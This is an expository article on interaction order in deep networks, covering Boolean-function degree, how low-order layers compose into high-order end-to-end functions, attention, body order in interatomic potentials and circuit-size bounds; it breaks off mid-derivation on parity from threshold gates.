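# Interaction Order per Layer and End to End in Deep Networks

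## What is interaction order, and in which variables is it counted?

The interaction order of a function is the largest number of its variables that one must consider jointly to write the function down. A shopping bill has order 1, because each item adds its price whatever else is in the basket. A lock that opens only when three switches are all on has order 3. The idea comes from the mathematics of Boolean functions, whose variables take only two values, and mathematicians in that field usually call it the degree. Neural network researchers use it to describe how many parts of an input, or quantities inside a network, act together to produce a result.

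The interaction order of a deep network depends on whether it is counted in the inputs to each layer or in the inputs to the whole network. Each layer may combine only two or three of the previous layer's outputs at a time, while the final output depends jointly on a very large number of the network's inputs. Low-order interactions in every layer therefore don't imply low-order interactions end to end.

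### The parts of a network

A deep neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (the activations) and computes a new list for the next layer. Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that receive a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predict the next one. At every token position, a transformer keeps a running sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back.

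Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers use many neurons to process the information within each position. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers prefer to describe the computation in terms of features. A feature is a quantity inside the network, usually a direction in its activations, used as a unit of description.

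Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give a simple example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. The model correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote the answer together with features for "capital".

### Functions as sums of products

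Take variables that are each 0 or 1. Any function of three of them has the form

f = c + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + c₁₂x₁x₂ + c₁₃x₁x₃ + c₂₃x₂x₃ + c₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃,

with one coefficient for every subset of the variables. Squares never appear, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, shows how to find the coefficients. For each combination of input values, write a product that equals 1 at that combination and 0 at all others, multiply it by the function's value there, and add up the results. XOR of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, gives x₁(1 − x₂) + (1 − x₁)x₂, or x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The expansion is unique, and the order of the function is the size of the largest set of variables that has a non-zero coefficient. XOR of two bits therefore has order 2. The sum x₁ + x₂ has order 1, and AND of three bits, which is just x₁x₂x₃, has order 3.

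Much of the literature instead codes false as +1 and true as −1. Substituting (1 − s)/2 for each x, where s is the new variable, converts a formula to this coding. The table recodes only the inputs and leaves the function's output unchanged.

| Function | In 0/1 variables | In +1/−1 variables | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two bits | x₁ + x₂ | 1 − ½s₁ − ½s₂ | 1 |
| XOR of two bits | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | ½ − ½s₁s₂ | 2 |
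| AND of three bits | x₁x₂x₃ | ⅛(1 − s₁ − s₂ − s₃ + s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃ − s₁s₂s₃) | 3 |

The AND of three bits has one term in 0/1 variables and eight in +1/−1 variables, where the AND of k bits has 2ᵏ. The XOR of three bits has seven terms in 0/1 variables but only two in +1/−1 variables, or one if the output is also +1 or −1. Anyone who reports a number of terms therefore has to say which coding they used. The order is the same in both codings, because substituting (1 − s)/2 into a product creates only terms in some or all of the same variables, and nothing else in the expansion can cancel a term of the largest size. In an introduction to Fourier analysis on the Boolean cube, de Wolf accordingly treats the two codings as variants of notation.

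O'Donnell also gives an equivalent description of order that does not mention products. A function has order at most k exactly when it is a sum of functions that each depend on at most k variables. This version is useful for networks because activations are real numbers. It also shows that order differs from non-linearity, since a function of one variable has order 1 however non-linear it is.

### The second difference

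To find out whether two variables interact, one can evaluate the function at four points and compute the second difference,

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The interaction between two binary variables in a function f is the effect of switching on the first while the second is on, minus the same effect while the second is off, or f(1,1) − f(0,1) − f(1,0) + f(0,0). This is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for x₁ + x₂ and 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 for XOR. The −2 is also the coefficient on x₁x₂ in the 0/1 expansion of XOR.

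If the function has other variables, they must be held fixed during the test, and the result can depend on their values. For AND of three bits, the second difference in x₁ and x₂ is 0 when x₃ = 0 and 1 when x₃ = 1. A non-zero result at any setting proves that some term contains both variables, but ruling out such a term requires a zero at every setting.

The same fact explains the unequal numbers of terms in the table. In 0/1 variables, the coefficient on x₁x₂ is the second difference with all other variables at 0. In +1/−1 variables, the coefficient on s₁s₂ is a quarter of the second difference averaged over all settings of the other variables. For AND of three bits, the 0/1 coefficient is 0 and the +1/−1 coefficient is ¼ × ½ = ⅛.

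For larger sets the test becomes a longer alternating sum. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, apply it to a single input, such as an image divided into patches. To compute the interaction of a set of patches, they mask everything outside the set and record the network's score, then repeat this for every subset, changing the sign with each patch removed. For two patches this gives the second difference, and for ten it takes 1,024 evaluations. The values 1 and 0 here mean "present" and "masked", so the result applies only to that image and that way of masking. Cheng and colleagues replace an image patch with its average value over the dataset and a word with a special token, and they note that such choices can introduce bias.

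### Exact order, concentration and the number of variables

Exact order is a strict measure, since a single term with a tiny coefficient can raise it. Bun (2022), in *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, gives the example of AND of n bits, which has order n although it is almost constant. With 20 bits, AND is true for one input in 1,048,576, so a function that always returns "false" is wrong only on that input.

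A looser measure takes account of how much the high-order terms contribute. If all combinations of +1 and −1 are equally likely, the variance of a function equals the sum of its squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. One can therefore divide the variance among the orders. The majority of three bits, with +1/−1 output, is

½s₁ + ½s₂ + ½s₃ − ½s₁s₂s₃.

Its exact order is 3, but three quarters of its variance lies in terms of order 1. O'Donnell calls a function ε-concentrated on degree up to k if the squared coefficients above order k add up to at most ε. Bun shows that this sum is also the mean squared error of the best approximation of order k or less, so a function concentrated on low degree is close, on average, to a low-order function.

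The two measures can differ greatly. The majority function on n bits has exact order n when n is odd. But a bound that O'Donnell derives implies that at least 90 percent of its variance lies at order 900 or below, even when n is 1,000,001.

However, the average depends on the distribution of inputs. If each of the 20 bits above is independently true 97 percent of the time, their AND is true about 54 percent of the time, so the constant "false" is no longer a good approximation, although the exact order is still 20. Text is nothing like a string of fair coin flips, so a claim that a language model is concentrated on low orders has to include a description of the inputs used to measure it.

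Neither measure gives the number of variables on which a function depends. The sum x₁ + … + xₙ has order 1 but depends on all n variables. A function that depends on at most k variables, called a k-junta, has order at most k, but the converse does not hold. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) distinguish concentration from junta-like dependence for the same reason in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*. On sequences of 256 tokens, they found that a handful of tokens had most of the influence on GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, but every token had some, so the models strictly depended on all 256.

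Low order does imply few variables when a function has only two possible outputs. O'Donnell proves that such a function of order k depends on at most k·2ᵏ⁻¹ variables, which is one variable for order 1, four for order 2 and twelve for order 3. *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) cites later work that improves the bound to a constant times 2ᵏ.

For a feature that switches on and off, the order can depend on whether it is measured before or after the threshold. The feature's pre-activation, the weighted sum it receives before the threshold is applied, can have order 1 while drawing on thousands of variables. The thresholded output is either on or off, and it cannot have order 1 unless it depends on a single variable. For example, the majority of three bits is computed by thresholding a sum of order 1, but the result has order 3. A report that a feature has "order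 1" may refer to the sum or to the thresholded output, and these are very different claims.

### Three counts of order

For a deep network there are three quantities that people might have in mind when they speak of its interaction order.

- **Layerwise order** is the order of one layer's map, counted in the features of the previous layer.
- **Order up to a layer** is the order of an intermediate feature, counted in the network's inputs.
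- **End-to-end order** is the order of the network's output, counted in the network's inputs.

A simplified version of the Dallas example shows how order per layer and order end to end can differ. Let three input bits record whether the prompt contains "Dallas", "state" and "capital". The first layer computes Texas = Dallas AND state, and copies the bit for "capital". The second layer computes Austin = Texas AND capital. Both layers have order 2. The Texas feature also has order 2 when counted from the inputs up to its layer, because the first layer works directly on the inputs. The output is the product of all three input bits, so its end-to-end order is 3. In a deeper network, the orders can multiply from layer to layer, which widens the gap.

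A transformer's residual stream carries the outputs of every earlier layer, so a layer can use features from any of them, not just the previous one. The layerwise count therefore has to include all the features available at the layer's input.

The output must be specified as well, because the order depends on it. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features made it name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give answers that were not capitals. If suppressing both would not bring Austin back, the second difference for "the top answer is Austin" is 1, so this yes-or-no output has order at least 2 in the two groups. But the same pattern would appear if each group added one point to a score and Austin won whenever the score was above 1.5, and that score has order 1.

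*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses additive scores of this kind. It replaces the network with a more interpretable model in which, on a single prompt with attention patterns held fixed, each feature's pre-activation is a linear function of the activations of earlier features. The pre-activation therefore has order 1 in those features, but this does not determine its order in the words of the prompt.

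The three counts are defined only relative to a choice of variables, because changing the variables can change the order. Take two bits s₁ and s₂ in +1/−1 coding and let t = s₁s₂. In terms of s₁ and s₂, the XOR of the bits has order 2. In terms of s₁ and t, the XOR is just t and has order 1, while the second bit is s₂ = s₁t and has order 2. Networks also allow many choices of variables. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. There is therefore no special reason to use the stream's individual coordinates as the variables.

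The field's vocabulary can also obscure which variables are being counted. In *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), "features" are words, sentences or image patches, which the method masks to measure their effect on the output. An interaction among three features is therefore end to end, whereas for Lindsey and colleagues it would be an interaction among quantities inside the model. Cheng and colleagues use "layerwise" in their title, but their variables are still patches of the input image. They train a linear classifier on the activations of an intermediate layer and count interactions among the patches in the classifier's score, so they measure order up to that layer.

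## How do low-order layers compute a high-order function?

If each first-layer feature is the product of two inputs, and each later feature is the product of two features from the previous layer, a second-layer feature can involve four inputs. A third-layer feature can involve eight and a tenth-layer feature 1,024, even though no layer multiplies more than two quantities at a time.

### The product rule

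Suppose that every feature in one layer has order at most r in the network's inputs, and that the next layer computes a function F of order k in those features. F is then a sum of products of at most k features. Expanding each feature in the inputs gives terms with at most r inputs each, so a product of k such terms contains at most k × r inputs. If an input appears twice, the identity x² = x (or s² = 1 in +1/−1 coding) removes the duplicate, which can only lower the count. F therefore has order at most k × r in the inputs, the product of the two orders.

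By the same argument, L layers of order k reach an order of at most kᴸ. An output of order d therefore needs at least log d / log k layers. For example, an output of order 1,024 needs at least ten layers of order 2, five of order 4 or two of order 32.

The order of a product is also at most the sum of the orders of its factors. If a layer multiplies a feature of order r by a single raw input, the order rises only to r + 1. A layer has to multiply two features of order r to double the order.

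This derivation assumes that the features take only two values. Any function of a two-valued feature is linear in it, so F is a sum of products. Real-valued features can break the rule. For example, a feature might be the sum of n bits, with n odd, and a layer might threshold it to compute their majority. That layer has order 1 because it depends on a single feature, but its output has order n in the bits.

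Either of two changes repairs the rule for real-valued features. The first requires each layer to be a polynomial and defines k as its ordinary degree, in which y² counts as 2. The second requires each feature to depend on at most k features of the previous layer, so the output depends on at most kᴸ inputs.

### Parity of 1,024 bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A network can compute it with a tree of XOR gates. The first layer takes the XOR of neighbouring pairs, the second takes the XOR of neighbouring pairs of results, and so on until one bit is left. For 1,024 bits, the tree has ten layers and 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 gates.

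| Layer | XOR gates | Order of each gate in the previous layer | Order up to this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 1,024 |

If inputs and outputs are +1 or −1, XOR is multiplication. The first layer computes s₁s₂, s₃s₄ and so on, and the last computes the product of all 1,024 inputs. The end-to-end order is 2¹⁰, so the tree reaches the bound, and nine layers of order 2 would not be enough. In 0/1 variables, each gate's expansion has three terms, and the end-to-end expansion has 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1.

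All the variance of parity lies at order 1,024. The best approximation of any lower order is a constant, which is no better than guessing. (Whether training would find the gates from examples is a separate question.)

The number of layers depends on how the gates are arranged as well as on how many there are. A chain that takes the XOR of the first two bits, then of the result and the third bit, and so on, also uses 1,023 gates of order 2, but it needs 1,023 layers because each gate after the first adds only one new bit.

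Parity is an extreme case. A milder one replaces the XOR gates with majorities of three bits, which have three quarters of their variance at order 1. Al-Dhalaan and Ben-David (2026), in *Monte Carlo to Las Vegas for Recursively Composed Functions*, study trees of this type, in which one gate is applied repeatedly to its own outputs. Ten layers of majorities take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 inputs, and the exact order is also 59,049.

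Order-1 terms account for ¾ of each gate's variance but only about 6 percent of the whole tree's. Each gate has a coefficient of ½ on each of its inputs, so each of the tree's 59,049 inputs has an order-1 coefficient of (½)¹⁰ in the final output. The squares of these coefficients add up to (¾)¹⁰, or about 0.06. The average order is still far below the maximum. For a single gate, the average order of the terms, weighted by their share of the variance, is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. These averages multiply from layer to layer when the inputs are independent fair coin flips, so the average for the tree is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

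### Two XORs and an AND

The function (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) is small enough to work out in full. Let the inputs be +1 or −1 and let the output be 1 for true and 0 for false. The XOR of a and b is then (1 − ab)/2, and AND is multiplication, so the function is

(1 − ab)/2 × (1 − cd)/2 = (1 − ab − cd + abcd)/4.

The composed function has order 4, the product of the two layers' orders (2 and 2). Its three coefficients other than the constant are equal in size, so one third of the variance is at order 4 and two thirds is at order 2.

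A two-layer network can compute this function with ReLU neurons, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

The neuron e equals 1 when a = +1 and b = −1, and 0 otherwise. The neuron f detects the opposite case, so e + f is the XOR of a and b. In the same way, g + h is the XOR of c and d. The second layer has a single neuron,

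i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which equals 1 exactly when both XORs are true.

What is the order of the second layer? Treat e, f, g and h as four free bits, with sixteen possible settings. The neuron's output is then 0, 0, 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether zero, one, two, three or four of the bits are on. The expansion that produces these values is

i = (ef + eg + eh + fg + fh + gh) − (efg + efh + egh + fgh) + efgh,

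which has order 4.

But the first layer can't produce all sixteen settings. The neurons e and f are never on together, because a − b and b − a can't both be positive, and the same goes for g and h. Only nine settings can occur. In all of them ef = 0 and gh = 0, which removes two of the pairs, all four triples and the last term. The remainder is

i = eg + eh + fg + fh = (e + f)(g + h),

which has order 2.

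The order of a layer therefore depends on which states the earlier layers can reach. The expansion is no longer unique over a restricted set of states, since adding any multiple of ef doesn't change its value on any reachable state. It is natural to define the layer's order as the lowest order of any expansion that is correct on the reachable states. Here that order is at least 2, because all four settings of e and g are reachable with f = h = 0, and the second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

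Al-Dhalaan and Ben-David call a complexity measure well-behaved only if restricting a function to a subset of its inputs, which gives a partial function, never increases the measure. Order meets this requirement because an expansion that is correct on every input is also correct on any subset. The product rule also works with the restricted order. It gives an exact bound of 2 × 2 = 4 for the network, whereas the unrestricted order gives 2 × 4 = 8, more than the number of input variables.

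Two experiments on the same layer of a trained network can therefore give different orders and both be correct. In this example, running the network on ordinary inputs would give order 2, while setting e and f to 1 by hand would reveal terms that play no part in the network's normal operation.

The choice of features can lower a layer's order even further. Suppose the first layer had sixteen features, one for each setting of a, b, c and d, so that exactly one was on at a time. Any function of the four inputs would then be a weighted sum of these features, so the second layer would have order 1, but each first-layer feature would have order 4. This tradeoff matters for transcoders, the sparse substitutes for MLP layers, which researchers have trained on this same XOR network.

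### When the product overstates the order

Let the first layer compute y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₂x₃ from +1/−1 inputs, and let the second layer multiply them. Both layers have order 2, so the bound is 4. But

(x₁x₂)(x₂x₃) = x₁x₂²x₃ = x₁x₃,

which has order 2. The two features share an input, which leaves only three distinct variables, and the shared input then cancels. If the variables were 0/1 and the gates were ANDs, the result would be x₁x₂x₃, of order 3. Sharing would still lower the order, but nothing would cancel.

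Neither can happen if the features depend on separate blocks of inputs. If a term of F contains k features, and each of those features has a term with r inputs, the product of these r-input terms has k × r different inputs. No other product of k or fewer features contains all of these inputs, so nothing can cancel it. Tal (2012), in *Properties and Applications of Boolean Function Composition*, shows that most standard complexity measures of Boolean functions multiply in this way when the blocks are separate.

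For Boolean functions defined on every input, order still multiplies, up to constant factors, when a polynomial only has to approximate the function and the blocks are separate. The approximate degree of a Boolean function is the lowest order of a polynomial that stays within ⅓ of it on every input. The upper bound on the approximate degree of a composition was already known, and Pednekar and Podder (2026) proved the matching lower bound in *A General Composition Theorem for Approximate Degree*.

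In trained networks, many features in a layer usually depend on the same words or pixels, so the product of the layerwise orders is only an upper bound on the end-to-end order. This bound is uninformative once it exceeds the number of inputs, because no order can be larger than that.

### Residual connections and attention

A transformer layer adds its output q(x) to the residual stream, so it turns the stream's contents x into x + q(x). Suppose every term of q is a product of two entries of the stream. After one layer, the stream contains terms of order 1 and 2. The second layer multiplies pairs of these, which gives orders 2, 3 and 4, and the old terms stay in the stream. After L layers, every order from 1 to 2ᴸ can be present. Without the residual connections, only terms of order 2ᴸ would remain.

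Residual connections do not change the network's maximum interaction order, because copying a feature has order 1. They also carry low-order terms to the output unless a later layer cancels them exactly. The output of a network with many layers may therefore consist mostly of low-order terms.

Attention layers need a separate count. For the token at position i, an attention head compares a projection of xᵢ (the query) with a projection of each xⱼ (the key) and uses the resulting score to weight a third projection (the value). Normally a function called softmax first turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Without softmax, the output is

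Σⱼ (query of xᵢ · key of xⱼ) × (value of xⱼ).

Each term multiplies one entry of xᵢ by two entries of xⱼ, so the layer has order 3 in the entries of the stream. Twelve such layers could reach order 3¹² = 531,441.

The order is lower when counted in token positions, because each term within one layer involves only positions i and j. After two layers, a term can involve five positions, because it multiplies three first-layer results, one at i and two at j, and each can add one more position. After three layers, the maximum is fourteen.

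Softmax changes the count because it exponentiates the scores and divides by a sum over all positions. *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (2025) replaces softmax with a polynomial of degree P and gives a maximum degree of 3P + 1 per layer, regardless of sequence length. With true softmax, no such maximum exists. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) proves that if a softmax attention layer agrees with any polynomial on even a small open region of inputs, the layer must be affine (a linear function plus a constant).

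On binary inputs, a softmax layer has a finite order, as every function does, but that order can be as high as the number of inputs. If we hold the attention weights fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues do, only the value varies and the layer has order 1.

### Saving units with depth

Compounding also reduces the number of units a network needs. Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Functions*, take a polynomial of degree 2 in each of two real variables, x and y, and raise it to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The result has degree 2¹¹ = 2,048 in each variable. By a lemma they cite, a network with one hidden layer can approximate it as closely as desired with 2,049 units. A deep network can use nine units for the original polynomial and three for each of ten successive squarings, for a total of 39 units in 11 layers.

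The lemma gives a sufficient number of units, so the comparison doesn't prove that a shallow network needs 2,049. The example also uses ordinary degree, which counts repeated factors. If x and y were bits, no power above the first would be needed, so the function would have order at most 2.

Their main theorem is closer to the parity tree. It covers smooth functions of d variables built as a binary tree, in which each node combines two values from the level below. To guarantee an error of at most ε, a shallow network that ignores the tree structure needs a number of parameters proportional to ε^(−d/r), where r is the number of derivatives the function has. For a deep network with the same tree structure, the number is proportional to ε^(−2/r). With eight variables, r = 2 and ε = 0.01, this gives 100 million for the shallow network and 100 for the deep one, ignoring constants. The deep network's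 exponent has 2 in place of d because each node has only two inputs. The theorem guarantees this advantage only for functions that have the tree structure.

### Body order in models of atoms

In computational chemistry, researchers already report order both per layer and for the whole network. Machine-learned interatomic potentials predict the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. Chemists write this energy as a sum of terms for single atoms, pairs, triplets and so on, and call the largest number of atoms in any one term the body order. This is interaction order with atoms as the variables. *The Design Space of E(3)-Equivariant Atom-Centered Interatomic Potentials* (Batatia, Batzner and colleagues, 2022) defines body order as the largest number of different atoms for which the mixed derivative is non-zero. The mixed derivative is the continuous counterpart of the alternating sums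 used for bits.

Many of these models are message-passing networks. In each layer, every atom receives messages computed from the current states of its neighbours and updates its own state. As *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) explains, a standard message depends on only two atoms' states, and the network builds up larger groups of atoms by stacking layers.

MACE, a widely used architecture, uses higher-order messages. Batatia, Kovács and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *MACE*, where they point out that a message's body order can be lower in the atoms' states than in their positions, because the states may already depend on several atoms. This is the difference between layerwise order and order up to a layer.

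*Evaluation of the MACE Force Field Architecture* (Kovács, Batatia and colleagues, 2023) gives a body order of 13 for two MACE layers. Each layer has body order 4, counting a central atom and three neighbours. In the second layer, each neighbour's state already involves four atoms, and the layer multiplies three such states around a new central atom, which gives 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. This is lower than the 4 × 4 = 16 given by the product rule because the three factors share the central atom, which counts only once.

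Other architectures increase interaction order at different rates. BOTNet, which Batatia, Batzner and colleagues built to keep body order explicit, raises that order by one with each layer, like the chain of XOR gates. SPACE, from Bigi, Domina and colleagues' *Overcoming the limitations of body-ordered potentials for atomistic machine learning* (2026), repeatedly multiplies features by themselves, so its order grows as it does in the tree.

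| Architecture | Step that raises the order | Largest order |
|---|---|---|
| BOTNet | Two-body messages, once per layer | t + 1 atoms after t layers |
| MACE | Products of three neighbour terms, once per layer | 4 atoms after one layer, 13 after two |
| SPACE | Self-products that double the order, usually six per layer | 64 neighbours after six products, at least 4,096 over several layers |

These counts assume that the network's other operations are linear. Applying an ordinary activation function such as tanh to the features in every layer would make the body order infinite. BOTNet and MACE therefore use a non-linear function only in the final readout, where it adds a remainder with no fixed order.

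Some evidence suggests that higher order per layer can substitute for depth. On a benchmark of a flexible drug-like molecule, Batatia, Kovács and colleagues found that models with two-body messages needed up to five layers before their accuracy levelled off, while MACE needed two. MACE stopped improving partly because each layer covers 5 Å and the molecule is about 9 Å across, so two layers already span it.

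In SPACE, the maximum interaction order quickly becomes too high to matter. An atom typically has fewer than 64 neighbours, and Bigi and colleagues note that the maximum order grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of atoms within reach grows only with the cube of the number of layers. They designed the architecture this way so that it would place no practical limit on order. They also rely on skip connections (residual connections) to keep all the lower orders available.

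A trained model may not use all the interaction orders its architecture can represent. In *Resolving the Body-Order Paradox of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Chong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained MACE and two other models on clusters of eight hydrogen atoms. They then computed each model's energy for every smaller group of atoms within a cluster and used alternating sums to separate the contributions of each order. MACE could represent all orders up to eight, the most that eight atoms allow, but its energy had significant terms only up to order four. The terms of a transformer called PET, whose softmax attention gives it no maximum order, did not decay as the order increased. In the quantum-mechanical calculations that supplied the training data, the terms alternated in sign and grew up to order eight.

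Despite these differences, all three models predicted the energies of whole clusters well, with errors below 0.025 electronvolts per atom. Chong and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained only complete clusters. The models had to extrapolate the energies of the fragments, which determine how the total divides into orders. When the researchers added about 1 percent of the available fragments to the training data, MACE and PET matched the reference almost completely up to order six. The fragments play the same role as the setting e = f = 1 in the XOR network. Models can agree on every input they normally receive and still have different orders, because the alternating sums include inputs that were not in the training data.

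## Does low order in every layer limit what a network can compute?

Low order in every layer limits what a network can compute only if the network's size or depth is also limited. Given enough units and layers, a network whose layers all have order 2 can compute any yes-or-no function of its input bits. A low end-to-end order, by contrast, excludes almost every such function, however large the network is.

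### Two-input gates are enough

A network can compute any yes-or-no function of n bits with no layer above order 2. For each input where the answer is yes, a tree of n − 1 AND gates can check whether the actual input matches it, and a tree of OR gates then combines the checks. Each gate has two inputs, so its order is at most 2. Some gates have to negate a bit first, but this doesn't raise the order, because NOT x is 1 − x.

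*Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2026) describes this construction as memorization because the circuit stores the function's truth table. The circuit needs at most n·2ⁿ gates for n input bits. For 20 bits, that is about 21 million gates in 25 layers.

Many functions need far fewer gates, including some of the highest possible order. A function that depends on all n bits needs at least n − 1 two-input gates, and the parity tree reaches order n with exactly that number. Without XOR gates, parity still requires only 3(n − 1) AND and OR gates if negation is free, a result by Schnorr for which Carmosino and colleagues give a new proof. For 1,024 bits, this is 3,069 gates instead of 1,023.

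### Most functions need enormous circuits

In 1949 Claude Shannon showed by counting that small circuits can compute only a tiny fraction of all functions. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits, and a function can output 0 or 1 on each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. Each gate in a circuit with S gates performs one of 16 two-input operations and takes its two inputs from the n + S available signals. *Separating Circuits* (2021) counts these choices for all S gates and divides by S!, because renumbering the gates doesn't change the circuit. When S is at least n, this leaves at most about (64eS)ˢ circuits, where e ≈ 2.718.

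For 20 bits and 45,000 gates, the formula gives roughly 2 to the power 1,030,500. There are 2 to the power 1,048,576 functions of 20 bits, so circuits of this size can compute fewer than one in 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ of them. Most functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates. Lecture notes on circuit complexity by Beame and Sabharwal (2004) give both this result and Lupanov's theorem that about 2ⁿ/n gates are enough for every function.

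*Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) extends Shannon's argument to circuits that may make errors as long as they beat chance by a fixed margin. For most functions, even these circuits need a number of gates that grows roughly as 2ⁿ/n.

The restriction comes from limiting both the number of inputs per gate and the number of gates. One gate would be enough to compute any function of n inputs if it could take all n, and two-input gates can also compute any such function if their number is unlimited.

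But Shannon's argument doesn't identify which functions are hard. For explicit functions (roughly, those with an efficient description), *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) reports that the best known lower bounds are only linear in n for size and logarithmic for depth. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) cites a bound of about 4n gates by Mishra and Santhanam, and proves a bound of about 17n/7 gates for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain type of logical formula can be true. So nobody has yet found an explicit function and proved that a network with order 2 in every layer and 100n gates cannot compute it.

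Yianni and Allahyar's proof uses a different kind of degree, found by writing a function as a sum of products with XOR in place of addition. AND of n bits still has degree n, but parity has degree 1. A function of degree D in this sense needs at least D − 1 gates other than XOR and its negation. The parity tree uses none of these gates, although its interaction order is n.

### Real-valued features

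With real-valued features, even order 1 in every layer excludes very little. Multiplication is a simple example:

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

Suppose the first layer computes two features, x + y and x − y, which both have order 1 in the inputs. The second layer squares each feature separately and subtracts the second square from the first, so it also has order 1 in those features. The result is 4xy, which has order 2 in the inputs.

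In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that a similar construction works for every continuous function of n variables on the unit cube. One can write it as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(φ_q1(x₁) + … + φ_qn(xₙ)),

where q runs from 0 to 2n and each Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable. Variables are combined only by addition, so this is a two-layer network with order 1 in both layers. It has just 2n + 1 intermediate features, so a limit on the number of features doesn't exclude much either.

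The complexity is now in the one-variable functions, which can be extremely irregular. The same trick is simpler with n bits. The single feature y = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + … has order 1 and a different value for every input, so any function of the bits is a function of y alone. But y needs n bits of precision, and the next layer may need a lookup table with 2ⁿ entries. A useful layerwise bound for real-valued features therefore has to limit the number of features and also either their precision or the shape of the functions applied to them.

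### What a low end-to-end order excludes

A bound on end-to-end order restricts a network much more when the output is yes or no, because a Boolean function of order d can depend on at most d·2ᵈ⁻¹ variables, however many inputs the network has. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy proved this limit in 1994.

Wellens (2019), in *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables*, summarizes the proof. The influence of a variable is the probability that flipping it changes the output when all inputs are equally likely. The influences of all the variables add up to at most d. If a variable is relevant, the change in the output when it flips is a non-zero polynomial of order at most d − 1. Such a polynomial is non-zero on at least a fraction 1/2ᵈ⁻¹ of inputs, so the variable has an influence of at least 1/2ᵈ⁻¹. For d = 3, the total influence is at most 3 and each relevant variable has an influence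 of at least ¼, so there can be at most 12 relevant variables.

Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks (2018), in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables*, removed the factor of d with a bound of 6.614·2ᵈ. Wellens lowered the constant to 4.416 and then, in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2020), to 4.394. These bounds improve on the original only for larger orders, starting at d = 9 for the constant 4.394.

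The bound cannot fall much further, because Chiarelli and colleagues also constructed functions of order d that depend on 3·2ᵈ⁻¹ − 2 variables. For d = 2, their function has four inputs s, t, x and y, each +1 or −1. It returns s·x if s = t and s·y otherwise. It has order 2 and depends on all four variables, the most the original bound allows.

| Order d | Largest number of variables in a known example | Nisan–Szegedy bound | 4.394·2ᵈ, rounded down |
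|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 35 |
| 10 | 1,534 | 5,120 | 4,499 |

Limiting end-to-end order to 3 excludes almost all functions of 20 bits. A function of order 3 or less depends on at most 12 of the bits. There are 125,970 ways to choose 12 bits and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ functions of any given 12, so fewer than 2⁴¹¹³ functions have order 3 or less. If every layer is limited to order 2 but end-to-end order is not limited, all 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions remain possible.

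The theorem assumes inputs with two values, and the bound is much weaker for inputs with many values, such as words. Suppose the first token in a sequence selects another position, and the output is a yes-or-no property of the token there. This function has order 2 in the token positions, since each of its terms involves only the first token and one other. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it can depend on 50,001 positions. *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables* (Valyuzhenich, 2026) proves a bound for inputs with three or more values, which is about 100,000 positions for order 2 and 50,000 values.

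### Parity from threshold gates

A layerwise claim about low-degree concentration, rather than exact order, may not hold end to end. The concentration weakened over ten layers in the tree of majority gates, and it can disappear entirely in a two-layer network with a modest number of units.

Let s be the number of ones among n bits, and let [s ≥ k] be a gate that outputs 1 when at least k bits are on. The features of a transcoder are threshold functions too, although their weights need not be equal. Parity is an alternating sum of n such gates:

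parity = [s ≥ 1] − [s ≥ 2] + [s ≥ 3] − … ± [s ≥ n].

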